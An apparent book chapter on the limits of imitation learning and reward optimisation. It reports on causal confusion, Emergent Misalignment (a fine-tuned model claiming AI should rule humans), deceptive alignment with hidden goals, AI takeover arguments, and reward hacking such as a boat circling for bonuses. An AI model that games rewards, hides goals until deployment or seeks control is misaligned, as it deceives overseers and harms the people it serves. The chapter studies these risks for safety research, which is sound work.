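Training gives each situation weight in proportion to how often it appears. If a certain kind of obstruction appears in one recorded decision per million, getting every such case wrong adds only 0.000001 to a program's error rate. Fixing the fault would barely improve the training objective, however serious a crash the fault could cause.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale reported in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) that plain behaviour cloning was inadequate even with 30 million examples of real driving. They altered the recorded paths to create collisions and departures from the road, then added penalties for those events to the training objective. Careful drivers rarely crash or leave the road, so recording more of their ordinary driving would produce such examples slowly.

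Robots have the same problem after a failed grasp. Gao and colleagues list recovery among the open challenges for learning robots, and describe a robot that closes its gripper without securing a cup. The robot may have used an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grasp, or moved too late. A program trained only on successful grasps has no examples of checking which of these happened, so the robot might move on to the sink with an empty gripper.

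Small changes in the scene can make imitated programs fail. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested robot programs trained largely on demonstrations. Modest changes, such as a different camera angle or starting position, reduced success from 95% to below 30%. A high score under the original conditions is therefore weak evidence of success under similar ones.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers keep the pedal down for many video frames, so in the recordings the light predicts braking very well. A program trained on these recordings can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the road. When the program drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it may never start braking. This is an example of causal confusion,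 in which a program relies on a cue that accompanies an action but does not cause it.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the program's observations, which made the clones perform worse. To remedy this, the researchers trained one network that could work with any subset of the observed features (20 features have about a million subsets), then used trial runs or questions to the demonstrator to find a subset that worked. The recordings alone aren't enough to choose a subset when the light and the road predict the driver's actions about equally well.

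Codevilla, Santana and colleagues found a related failure in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). They cloned an expert driving program in CARLA, a driving simulator, and some clones stopped and did not start again. The clones received the car's own speed as input, so they could learn the rule "if stationary, stay stationary". Suppose a car waits at a red light for 20 seconds and the program makes ten decisions a second. The rule matches the demonstrator on 199 of 200 decisions and is wrong only at the moment of departure. The researchers reduced the problem by also training the network to predict speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use what was visible on the road.

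Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds differed considerably in how often they completed their routes. The seeds determined the initial weights and the order of the examples. Starting from weights already trained on ordinary photographs reduced the spread but did not remove it. Retraining can therefore change how well a program drives even if the developer changes nothing on purpose.

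More recent work has found other misleading cues. In *LEAD* (2025), Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues point out that expert programs in CARLA can use information about vehicles hidden from the clone's sensors. The recordings then show the expert braking for no visible reason, and a clone can only associate the braking with something else in the picture. After they narrowed the gap between what the expert and the clone could see, and gave the clone better information about its route, it scored more than twice the previous best on two benchmarks. The robot programs in *LIBERO-Plus* largely ignored their written instructions, which would be easy to miss in a test where the scene itself indicates which task to do.

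High accuracy on recordings and poor performance in use can suggest causal confusion, but compounding error produces much the same pattern. Changing only the suspected cue is a more direct check. If the program no longer brakes for a pedestrian when the dashboard light is covered, it was using the light.

### Flawed examples for language models

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in the example responses, including those in false statements and insecure code. Its objective does not mark these flaws as mistakes, so the model produces them too if they are common enough.

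In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the weakness. On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

The model also changed in ways that its training examples did not demonstrate. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should rule over humans. The original model never gave such answers to these questions. This wider effect depended on the context of the examples as well as the code. It did not appear when the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class.

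The result shows that a fine-tuned model's behaviour outside its examples can differ sharply from anything in them. However, every example in this data set was flawed, so the figures don't show the effect of a few bad examples in a large, careful collection.

### Could an accurate imitator of people be dangerous?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a program able to imitate almost anything a person does would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A program that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person, and a highly advanced imitator should not be. For this reason, Cohen and Hutter think that anyone who predicts that such a program would cause extinction needs an unusually careful argument.

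They answer six opposing arguments, which they take mostly from online essays and restate in their own words. Not all the people who made these arguments expect the disaster to happen. Christiano thinks his argument is possibly correct, and Branwen considers his scenario only plausible enough to discuss.

### Goals inside a predictor

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, needs goals, contrary to what people often suppose. It needs them to choose what information to acquire and which problem-solving strategies to use. He considers a powerful process of this kind dangerous if it doesn't share human values, even if its only goal is to answer questions.

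Cohen and Hutter apply this argument to imitators. Predicting a person well may require a component that directs the program's attention to whatever improves the prediction. If controlling humanity would secure more resources for prediction, the component might pursue that control.

They reply that the component would probably model the effects of its actions as ending when the calculation that produces the next prediction ends, so it would have no reason to try to influence anything outside that calculation. During training, its choices have affected only this calculation. A model in which the effects extend to a computer on Earth and the world around it would also fit the component's experience, but it would be less simple, because it needs extra machinery to work out how each possible choice would alter that particular computer. Detailed knowledge of Earth doesn't supply this machinery,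 because it covers only the action the component really takes and not the alternatives it is comparing.

This is plausible for a program that makes isolated predictions. It is less clear for a program whose outputs affect its later inputs, because those inputs give it evidence that its outputs have consequences. Nobody has measured how complex the two models would be inside a real network.

In 2023 Yudkowsky gave a shorter argument about imitators themselves. If a program can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means, he wrote, "somewhere inside you is the ability to do math and means-end reasoning." The worry is that the program could use this ability for ends of its own. Cohen and Hutter answer that human planning is competent but a bit lazy, and very different from a search that would use every available resource. They also distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. A planning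 routine could work out which emails would get a computer factory built, but someone would still have to send them. The routine's output would be dangerous in itself only if the routine had been asked to plan actions that write values into its own machine's memory, and simulating a person's reasoning doesn't require that.

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) discuss deceptive alignment, in which a program behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal later. Cohen and Hutter adapt their argument to imitation by comparing two networks. One simulates the person and outputs the result. The other contains a part with a goal of its own. That part makes the network imitate the person during training, so that training won't change the goal, and pursues the goal after release. Both networks could get the same training score, so the recordings couldn't be used to tell them apart.

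Cohen and Hutter object that the original examples involve reinforcement learning. They also doubt that the goal-directed part would form the necessary beliefs. It would have to regard itself as persisting after the next update to the network's parameters, but nothing in the prediction task requires this.

They then examine the updates themselves:

1. The deceptive network must contain some part that accurately computes what a person would do.
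2. During training, the goal-directed part affects the output only by approving that computation.
3. A fixed "yes" would do the same job, so training can reuse the goal-directed part's parameters for something that improves predictions.
4. The goal-directed part has only one acceptable choice, approval, so it can't steer the updates away from itself.

They compare this to a network that has learned to identify both images and sounds. If training continues on images alone, its skill with sounds decays as the shared parameters adapt to images. They concede that the argument isn't conclusive, and that networks which reuse the same parameters in several places complicate it. The argument gives a reason to expect hidden goals to erode but no estimate of how quickly, so a developer can't use it to decide when a finished network is safe.

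### Simpler explanations of the same recordings

Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe* (2019) starts from the premise that learning methods tend to find simple explanations. A flexible program trained to imitate human decisions would probably learn an inexact version of the planning behind them. For example, it might learn to plan with no time limit even though the person plans only a limited time ahead. Such a planner could seek power as a means to its ends. Krueger says the concern applies to any demonstrator that plans over long periods, and that he is quite uncertain how much it matters.

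Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator clever enough to take over the world should also be able to distinguish human planning from perfect planning. The imitator has to explain the whole data set, and no human has ever acted like a planner who takes over the world to make sure of finishing a task. A rule that behaves like a person most of the time and like a perfect planner in a few special contexts would be needlessly complicated. An advanced learning algorithm will probably make any small change to the rule that would fit the data better.

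The brake light example shows that this reply works if the recordings contain situations where the right and wrong rules give different actions, because training can then correct the wrong rule. Ordinary human behaviour differs in almost every situation from what a program planning to conquer the world would do, so the extreme version of Krueger's worry looks weak. A program that plans twice as far ahead as its demonstrator is harder to rule out, because the two might make the same choice in most of the recorded decisions.

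Christiano's 2016 essay, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, considers an idealised predictor that weighs every program that could have produced its data, favouring shorter ones. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises the argument that many of these programs contain agents with preferences, who will try to influence the predictor and succeed. The agents could output exactly what the predictor observes for a long time, then insert a well-timed error that serves their interests.

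Cohen and Hutter object that the beings would have to guess which world, and which stream of data within it, the predictor is observing. Suppose they choose at random from a distribution $D$ over worlds worth influencing. Let $\ell$ be the length in bits of each part of an explanation. The two explanations then cost

$$\ell(D) + \ell(\text{our data} \mid D) \quad\text{and}\quad \ell(\text{beings who sample from } D) + \ell(\text{our data} \mid D).$$

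The second term is the same in both, so the beings gain nothing by guessing. The only remaining difference is between the number of bits needed to describe $D$ directly and the number needed to describe beings who would choose it. Cohen and Hutter think the direct description is much shorter. If it were 20 bits shorter, the explanation with the beings would get about a millionth of the weight the direct one gets.

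The argument is still disputed. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* expresses many reservations but gives the argument some credence, because the idealised predictor does not expect to be running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Real networks, unlike the idealised predictor, don't weigh every possible program, so settling the dispute about the predictor would not establish how they behave.

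### Continuing a story about a dangerous AI

Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is a short story meant to help readers imagine a sudden rise in AI capability. It draws on research into reinforcement learning as well as self-supervised prediction, so it isn't only about imitators. Cohen and Hutter take from it the argument that a text imitator could come to treat its own recent outputs as the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and would then continue that origin story by taking over.

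They answer that "people on Earth wrote this" is normally the better explanation of the text. Someone could deliberately start such a story, but the imitator would then continue it as a human author would, and a human author can describe a character conquering an imaginary world without knowing how to conquer the real one.

*Emergent Misalignment* is relevant to both sides of this exchange. A model fine-tuned on insecure code started giving answers that would suit a fictional villain, so a model can take on a role its fine-tuning examples never spelled out. But hostile answers fall far short of a workable plan for taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter's reply is about extinction, and an imitator could still do the kinds of harm people already know how to do.

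### What the dispute turns on

The argument requires the imitator to be accurate on very rare events. Even if no human demonstrator would ever seize control, it takes tens of millions of recorded runs, with a million candidate programs, for the whole-run bound of Foster and colleagues to guarantee that the imitator's chance of doing so is below one in a million. The bound is an upper limit, so the real chance could be far smaller. It also assumes that the program works in the same conditions as the people it copied. In a reply to comments on his essay, Krueger says he doesn't think it realistic to assume imitation indistinguishable from a human, and that he is worried about systems people might build in the coming decades.

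No human has had total control over humanity, so no recording shows what a person would do with it. The restraint people show in the recordings may be partly due to a lack of ability. A commenter on Krueger's essay notes that an imitation of a person might run extremely fast without being qualitatively more intelligent, and that many copies could run at once. This could put the imitator in situations no demonstrator has faced. The argument would then rest mainly on the claim that very few people would accept extinction, and on the imitator having learned this attitude well enough to keep it in such situations.

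Finally, the demonstrators have to be human. If the examples come from a program trained to maximise reward, an accurate copy may reproduce strategies that no person would use. The argument also doesn't cover systems trained on reward after imitation, and Cohen and Hutter regard reinforcement-learning agents that plan over long periods as a serious danger. Most leading language models have had such reward training, usually with a penalty for departing from an imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that this penalty does not reliably prevent bad behaviour, even when the imitator is an idealised Bayesian predictor.

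## What reward optimisation guarantees

A reward optimiser has no demonstrator to be measured against, so theorists compare it with the best it could have done. The comparison is simplest in a multi-armed bandit, where a learner repeatedly chooses from the same $K$ actions and sees only the reward of the action it took. The server in the time-out example faces this problem if it ignores the queue and looks for the single time-out that works best overall.

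### Regret

Let $\mu_i$ be the average reward of action $i$, $\mu^\star$ the largest of these averages and $I_t$ the action the learner takes in round $t$. Its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\mu^\star - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{I_t}.$$

If the best time-out earns 0.8 per request on average and the learner spends 85 requests on one that earns 0.6, its regret is 17 units. This version of regret, which theorists often call pseudo-regret, ignores random variation in the individual rewards.

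A learner that never experiments can settle on a bad action, but one that experiments constantly keeps paying for it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe a way to balance the two called the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm. For rewards between 0 and 1, one version gives each action the score

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_i}}$$

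and takes the action with the highest score. Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward the action has earned so far and $N_i$ is the number of times the learner has tried it. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, so an action can score well because it has done well or because the learner has hardly tried it.

Suppose that after 1,000 requests a 2-second time-out has averaged 0.80 over 915 trials, and a 1-second time-out has averaged 0.60 over 85. Their scores are 0.887 and 0.885, so the learner picks 2 seconds. As $t$ grows, the bonus for the 1-second time-out slowly rises until the learner tries it again. If the averages stay the same, the learner will have tried it only about 170 times by request 10,000.

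When the gaps between actions are fixed, the regret of UCB grows only as the logarithm of $T$. Small gaps are harder to detect, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{KT}$ on some problem. UCB comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound, and a variant called MOSS matches it up to a constant. With 10 actions and 100,000 rounds, $\sqrt{KT}$ is 1,000 units, or 0.01 per round. To see why, suppose the learner tries each action 10,000 times. Its average reward for each action is then uncertain by roughly $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so it can't reliably detect an action that is better by that much, and may lose 0.01 in every round.

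This bound limits total regret, so it permits large losses on individual requests. A learner that loses one unit on 1,000 requests and nothing on the other 99,000 has the same regret as one that loses 0.01 on all 100,000. Bandit theory began with clinical trials, where each of those 1,000 losses could be a patient given the wrong treatment.

The bound also applies only to regret averaged over possible runs. If the best action does badly in its first few trials, UCB may rarely try it again for a long time. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the probability of regret proportional to $T$ shrinks only as a power of $T$, and that algorithms that aren't given $T$ in advance can hardly improve on this.

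When the server looks at the queue, it chooses among rules instead of single time-outs. The usual worst-case bound for $N$ candidate rules is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$, which is about 3,700 units for a million rules in the example above. As with imitation, the bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

### Learning without falling far behind

A company with a website that already works may not be able to afford the early losses. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a firm that must never fall more than 10% behind the revenue its existing page would have earned. If $\mu_0$ is the average reward of the existing choice, or default, and $\alpha$ is the share the firm can afford to lose, the requirement is

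$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad\text{for every round } t.$$

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows in each round:

1. Find the action that UCB would take.
2. Add up a pessimistic estimate of the rewards so far, including that action, using the lower end of each confidence interval.
3. Take the action if the total still meets the requirement. Otherwise, take the default.

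Suppose the default earns 0.8 per round and $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the learner must average at least 0.72. Each round of the default then adds a surplus of 0.08. An untested action might earn nothing, which is 0.72 too little, so the learner needs nine rounds of the default to offset one trial. Once it has enough evidence that the new action earns at least 0.72, it can use that action freely.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the requirement holds in every round. The extra regret is of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, up to a logarithmic factor, and they show that some extra regret is unavoidable. A simpler plan would use the default until the budget covers the worst regret that ordinary UCB could incur. If that regret were 1,000 units, the learner would try nothing new for 12,500 rounds. In simulations with a default that earned 0.5 and a best action that earned 0.6,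 Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB.

The guarantee covers the sum of average rewards, so an unlucky run of actual rewards can still fall below the limit. The sum also combines results for everyone the program has dealt with. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) suggests using such constraints in health care, but a limit on the total would allow a harmful experiment on one patient if the results for earlier patients were good enough.

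*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to learners that see a situation before they choose, provided the average reward is a linear function of known features. It compares the learner's reward with what the company's existing strategy would have earned in the same situations.

### Scoring a new program from old logs

Developers can estimate an untested program's reward from the old program's records, without experimenting on users. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. Agarwal and colleagues weight the records by dividing each reward by the probability of the recorded action. This gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be far from that average.

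Suppose the old server chose a 1-second time-out at random for one request in 100, and a new rule would choose it every time. The reward is 1 if the user gets a prompt reply and 0 otherwise, and the 1-second time-out earns 0.5 on average. To estimate the new rule's average reward, we average over all the records, counting each prompt reply after a 1-second time-out as 100 and every other record as 0. Among 1,000 records there should be about five such replies, which gives the correct estimate of 0.5. But there could easily be three or eight, which would give 0.3 or 0.8.

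Someone who wants to deploy the rule needs a lower bound on its reward, and this is harder to get than an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for the purpose, subtracts a margin from the average of $n$ records:

$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $b$ is the largest value a record could take and $\delta$ is the chance of error. In the example $b$ is 100, so at 95% confidence the margin is 3.9, which is useless for a reward that can't exceed 1. Getting the margin down to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million records. If the new rule itself were running, 150 would be enough.

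Runs with many decisions make this worse. The weight for a complete run is a product over its $H$ steps:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The developer doesn't need to know how the environment behaves, because its transition probabilities are the same under both programs and cancel out. But if the new program always takes a particular action at each of 20 steps, and the old program takes that action only half the time, then only about one in a million of the old program's runs matches the new program at every step, and that run is counted as about a million runs.

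### A lower bound that survives rare runs

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive useful bounds from such data. They scale each run's total reward to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by the run's weight, and replace any result above a threshold $c$ with $c$. Capping never raises the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The margin then depends on $c$ instead of the largest possible weight.

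A low threshold $c$ discards too much of the reward, and a high one makes the margin too wide. Thomas and colleagues choose $c$ using a twentieth of the runs and calculate the bound from the rest, because the proof requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the data it is applied to.

One test of the method used 100,000 runs of mountain car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Each run had 20 steps. The average weighted reward was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but in principle a single run could have scored over a billion. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000. An inequality that uses the measured variance gave −129,703, and another that depends on the largest value observed gave 0.055. The capped version gave 0.154.

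That last figure supports the assurance claim that, with 95% confidence, the new program's expected reward is at least 0.154. The claim requires independent runs, correctly recorded probabilities and an environment that stays the same after the switch. The old program doesn't need to have tried every action, because total rewards are never negative on this scale and actions missing from the log can only make the estimate too low.

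The method still needs a lot of data. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) reports that its lower bound stayed close to zero on a task with few runs, and that a tight bound can take ten million runs. The paper's own method gave a much higher one once it had enough data, but it assumes that similar situations and actions have similar value.

Many researchers settle for approximate intervals. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes strict intervals as usually too pessimistic and uses normal approximations in its experiments. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), bounds calculated by repeatedly resampling the recorded runs need about a tenth of the data. But their stated 95% confidence is approximate, and this should be disclosed in any assurance case that uses them.

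The amount of data a developer needs depends heavily on how much the new program differs from the one that produced the logs. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) bounds the new program's reward using a penalty that grows with the divergence between the runs the two programs would produce. The learner maximises estimated reward minus this penalty. Old logs therefore give the strongest guarantees for programs that behave much like the old one, even though the aim is to find a better one.

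Developers can also improve a program repeatedly. *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics* (Niekum) describes a loop that proposes a new program, calculates a lower bound on its reward, and accepts or rejects it. If each test has at most a chance $\delta$ of accepting a bad program, the chance of accepting one over $k$ rounds is at most $\min\{1, k\delta\}$. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives this limit as a correction. With $\delta$ at 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing. Keeping the total at 5% over those 20 rounds would require a $\delta$ of 0.25%.

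All these lower bounds apply to the average total reward across runs. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) gives a guaranteed band around the whole distribution of total rewards. A developer could use it to put an upper bound on the share of runs that score below some level, which matters more than the average when a single bad run means a crash.

### Problems with many steps

A learner exploring a many-step problem has to discover both where its actions lead and what reward they earn. Theorists bound either its regret over a series of runs or its sample complexity, the number of runs it needs before its program is probably within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

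The standard theorems assume that the learner observes the full state, that the transition probabilities and average rewards never change, and that there is a finite list of states. Up to constants and logarithms, good algorithms need about

$$\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions and each step earns between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% of the largest possible total, this is $10{,}000\,SA$. A small maze with 100 squares and four moves would need on the order of four million runs.

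The formula gives no usable number for a program that takes images as input. Even if every pixel in ALVINN's 30 by 32 camera image were either black or white, there would be about $10^{289}$ possible images. If the learner can't assume that similar images call for similar steering, what it learns from one image doesn't help it with any other.

Neural networks work because they generalise between images, so newer theorems replace the count of states with a measure of how complicated the program or its predictions can be. These theorems usually assume that the correct predictions belong to a known, well-behaved family, and often that the learner can solve a hard optimisation problem exactly. Nobody knows how to check the first assumption for a large network on a real task, and ordinary training doesn't satisfy the second. The measures also tend to be so large that the bound exceeds the maximum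 possible loss, as happened with the count of candidate networks for imitation.

Guarantees that each update will improve the program are also hard to achieve in practice. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that an early method with this guarantee needs an enormous number of samples. A later one, trust region policy optimisation, limits how far each update can move the program, but developers have to relax the theory to make the calculation practical, so the version they run differs slightly from the one in the proof.

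A conservative learner also gets weaker protection here. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that going back to the old program may not build up the budget straight away, because the new program may have left the system in a bad state. If the van is in a ditch, a good driver who takes over earns no reward until the van is out. A requirement based on long-run averages can therefore hold while the actual runs go badly.

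### Limits on expected cost

Developers often want to maximise one thing while limiting another, such as speed and collisions. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and adds a separate cost $C$ for each step, with a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

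The limit applies to the expected cost, not to the cost of each run. If cost measures damage and the limit is $d = 1$, a program that does 1 unit of damage on every run satisfies the constraint, and so does one that does no damage on 99 runs out of 100 and 100 units on the other. An operator would probably find the second much harder to accept.

Berducci and Grosu make the limit easier to interpret by assigning a cost of 1 when a run breaks a safety requirement and ending the run there. The expected cost is then the probability of failure, with later failures discounted more. In their example, a cart balancing a pole has to pass under a hanging obstacle, so it must tilt the pole without dropping it. Without a discount, $d = 0.01$ would allow one failure in 100 runs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 500 has a discounted cost of only about 0.007, so a program that drops the pole at step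 500 on every run would still satisfy the limit. A developer who wants to limit the probability of failure itself has to leave the discount out of the cost.

Writing down a constraint doesn't ensure that training satisfies it, because the expected cost has to be estimated, and a program that meets the limit on its training runs may exceed it on new ones. Berducci and Grosu therefore use high-confidence off-policy evaluation to check a new program before accepting it, so their guarantee depends on the same conditions as that method and needs as much data.

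### Readable code from a reward

The system built by Natarajan and colleagues returns its finished program as short if-then-else rules, so an engineer can read it and put it straight into ordinary software.

The learner has no formula for the reward, but it can adjust a number by changing it slightly and checking whether the reward improves. If 2.1 seconds scores better than 2.0, the learner moves up, and if it scores worse, the learner moves down. Natarajan and colleagues prove regret bounds for learning a constant or a linear rule when the reward is concave and Lipschitz. Roughly, a concave reward has a single peak, so the learner can't get stuck on a lower one. A Lipschitz reward changes only by a limited amount when the decision changes slightly.

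Time-outs can break both conditions. Suppose each attempt is equally likely to get a reply after 1 second or after 4 seconds, independently of earlier attempts. If the server gives up just after 1 second, users wait 2 seconds on average. If it gives up just before 4 seconds, they wait nearly 5, because the server abandons slow replies just before they arrive. With any time-out over 4 seconds, the server receives every reply and the average falls to 2.5. A learner that starts at 4.5 seconds and makes only small changes never finds the better setting just over 1 second, because those changes don't affect the average wait.

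No such bound exists for the if-then-else rules themselves. Moving the threshold in "if $q > 60$" can switch a whole group of requests from one branch to the other, so a small change in the rule may cause a jump in the reward. The evidence for these rules comes instead from experiments, in which Natarajan and colleagues found them competitive with hand-written procedures. This is a respectable result for an automatic method, but not a reason to replace hand-written rules that already work. The stronger argument for readable code is that someone can inspect it, even if the learner didn't find the best rule.

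### The reward as written

All of these results hold for any reward function that meets their technical conditions, whether or not it measures what the developer wants. With the server reward that ignores unfinished requests, low regret means only that the program scores close to the best possible on that flawed measure. A conservative bandit rewarded for clicks will maintain 90% of the clicks even if sales collapse. Misleading headlines that attract more clicks would even allow it to experiment more.

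Writing a good reward is hard, even for engineers who know their system. *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization*, by Tandon, Mishra and colleagues, says that designing correct and useful rewards for large computer systems is highly challenging and depends on expert knowledge.

A regret bound covers only one reward function. If that function leaves something out, a learner with a perfect guarantee can still engage in reward hacking without violating the bound. The whole-run bound for imitation is less exposed to this problem because it covers anything one could measure from a run.

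## How reward-optimised programs fail

In 2016, Clark and Amodei described a program that played a boat-racing game by going round in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the track. The bonuses raised its score, so it did well by the reward as written. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) starts from cases like this one and examines when a developer can safely optimise an imperfect reward.

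### When a higher score means a worse program

Skalse and colleagues distinguish the true reward, which measures what the developer wants, from the proxy, which training uses. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the expected totals that program $\pi$ earns under each. The two rewards are hackable, for a given set of programs, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

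Replacing $\pi$ with $\pi'$ then raises the score and makes the program worse at its job.

One example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 unit to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would gain more from the two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never scores one combination of rooms above another that is worth more to the owner.

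Small changes in value can make a safe proxy unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. Raising the kitchen's value from 2 to 3 makes the proxy hackable, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together but scores lower on the proxy.

These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, and every room is again worth 1, a robot that cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else scores 0.5 a day. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day scores 0, although it is worth twice as much to the owner.

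Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all programs, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every program identically or if one of them gives every program the same total. A program's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Two rewards that rank programs differently have weights that point in different directions, so some small change in those frequencies raises one expected reward and lowers the other.

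If the developer chooses from a finite list of programs, a useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result to exclude lists where the programs' frequencies all lie on one straight line. The theorem doesn't give the developer a way to find such a proxy, or to check whether the one already in use is unhackable.

The definition is strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never reach the bad program. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a test that is closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward when a base program, such as typical human driving, is in control. It is hackable if the program that maximises it earns less true reward than the base program. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict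 than the first. The newer test is also easier to use in an assurance case, because a developer can often measure how well the base program performs.

Early experiments suggest that reward hacking is common but not inevitable. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for a range of environments in 2022, and that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising. Steady progress early in training is therefore weak evidence about what further training will do. Better optimisation can also produce unexpected behaviour. In one simulated running task, a program learned a cartwheel so effective that it broke the simulator.

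### Small errors in a learned reward

Developers who can't write down a reward often learn one from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. They can test the reward model on comparisons held back from its training, but a good result is little evidence about the final language model.

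Suppose a server can choose among three time-outs, and a reward model has learned from old records how satisfied users are with each.

| Time-out | Share of records | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 60% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 5 seconds | 39% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 seconds | 1% | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The learned reward is wrong by less than 0.02 on average over the records. A program that maximises it always picks 0.1 seconds and earns 0.10 instead of 0.80. This loss is 38 times the average error because the largest error is on an action that is rare in the records, and the program takes that action every time.

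*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same mechanism in language models, where optimisation concentrates on responses whose learned reward is much too high. The average error limits the damage if the new program's choices are much like those in the records. If no action is more than twice as common as in the records, the program's average error is at most twice that in the records, or about 0.04. But always choosing 0.1 seconds makes that action 100 times as common, which raises the limit to 1.84, and that is useless for a reward between 0 and 1.

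More records of short time-outs would correct this error, but in other cases more data doesn't help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that is too simple to match people's judgements everywhere. Training gives it the best fit to the responses the language model produced at the start. As the language model changes, that fit stops being the best one, so the process may miss the best program even with unlimited comparisons.

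*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a more extreme result using a problem with three states, which can be illustrated with a delivery van. The van earns nothing at the depot, loses 1 unit for every step it spends loaded, and earns 11 when it delivers, after which it is back at the depot. Each attempt to load succeeds half the time. The best plan is to load and deliver without delay, which earns an average of 2.5 units a step.

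Suppose people judge short clips of the van by how promising the situation looks. They prefer a loaded van to an empty one, because a delivery usually follows. The reward model that best fits these judgements gives each state its long-run value instead of its reward. If we set the depot's score to 0, being loaded scores 5 and delivering scores 8.5. A van that stays loaded earns 5 a step under this learned reward, while one that makes deliveries earns about 3.4. The optimised program therefore never delivers, and its true reward is −1 a step. Held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem, since the reward model predicts them as well as any reward model could.

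### Exploits in office-like computer work

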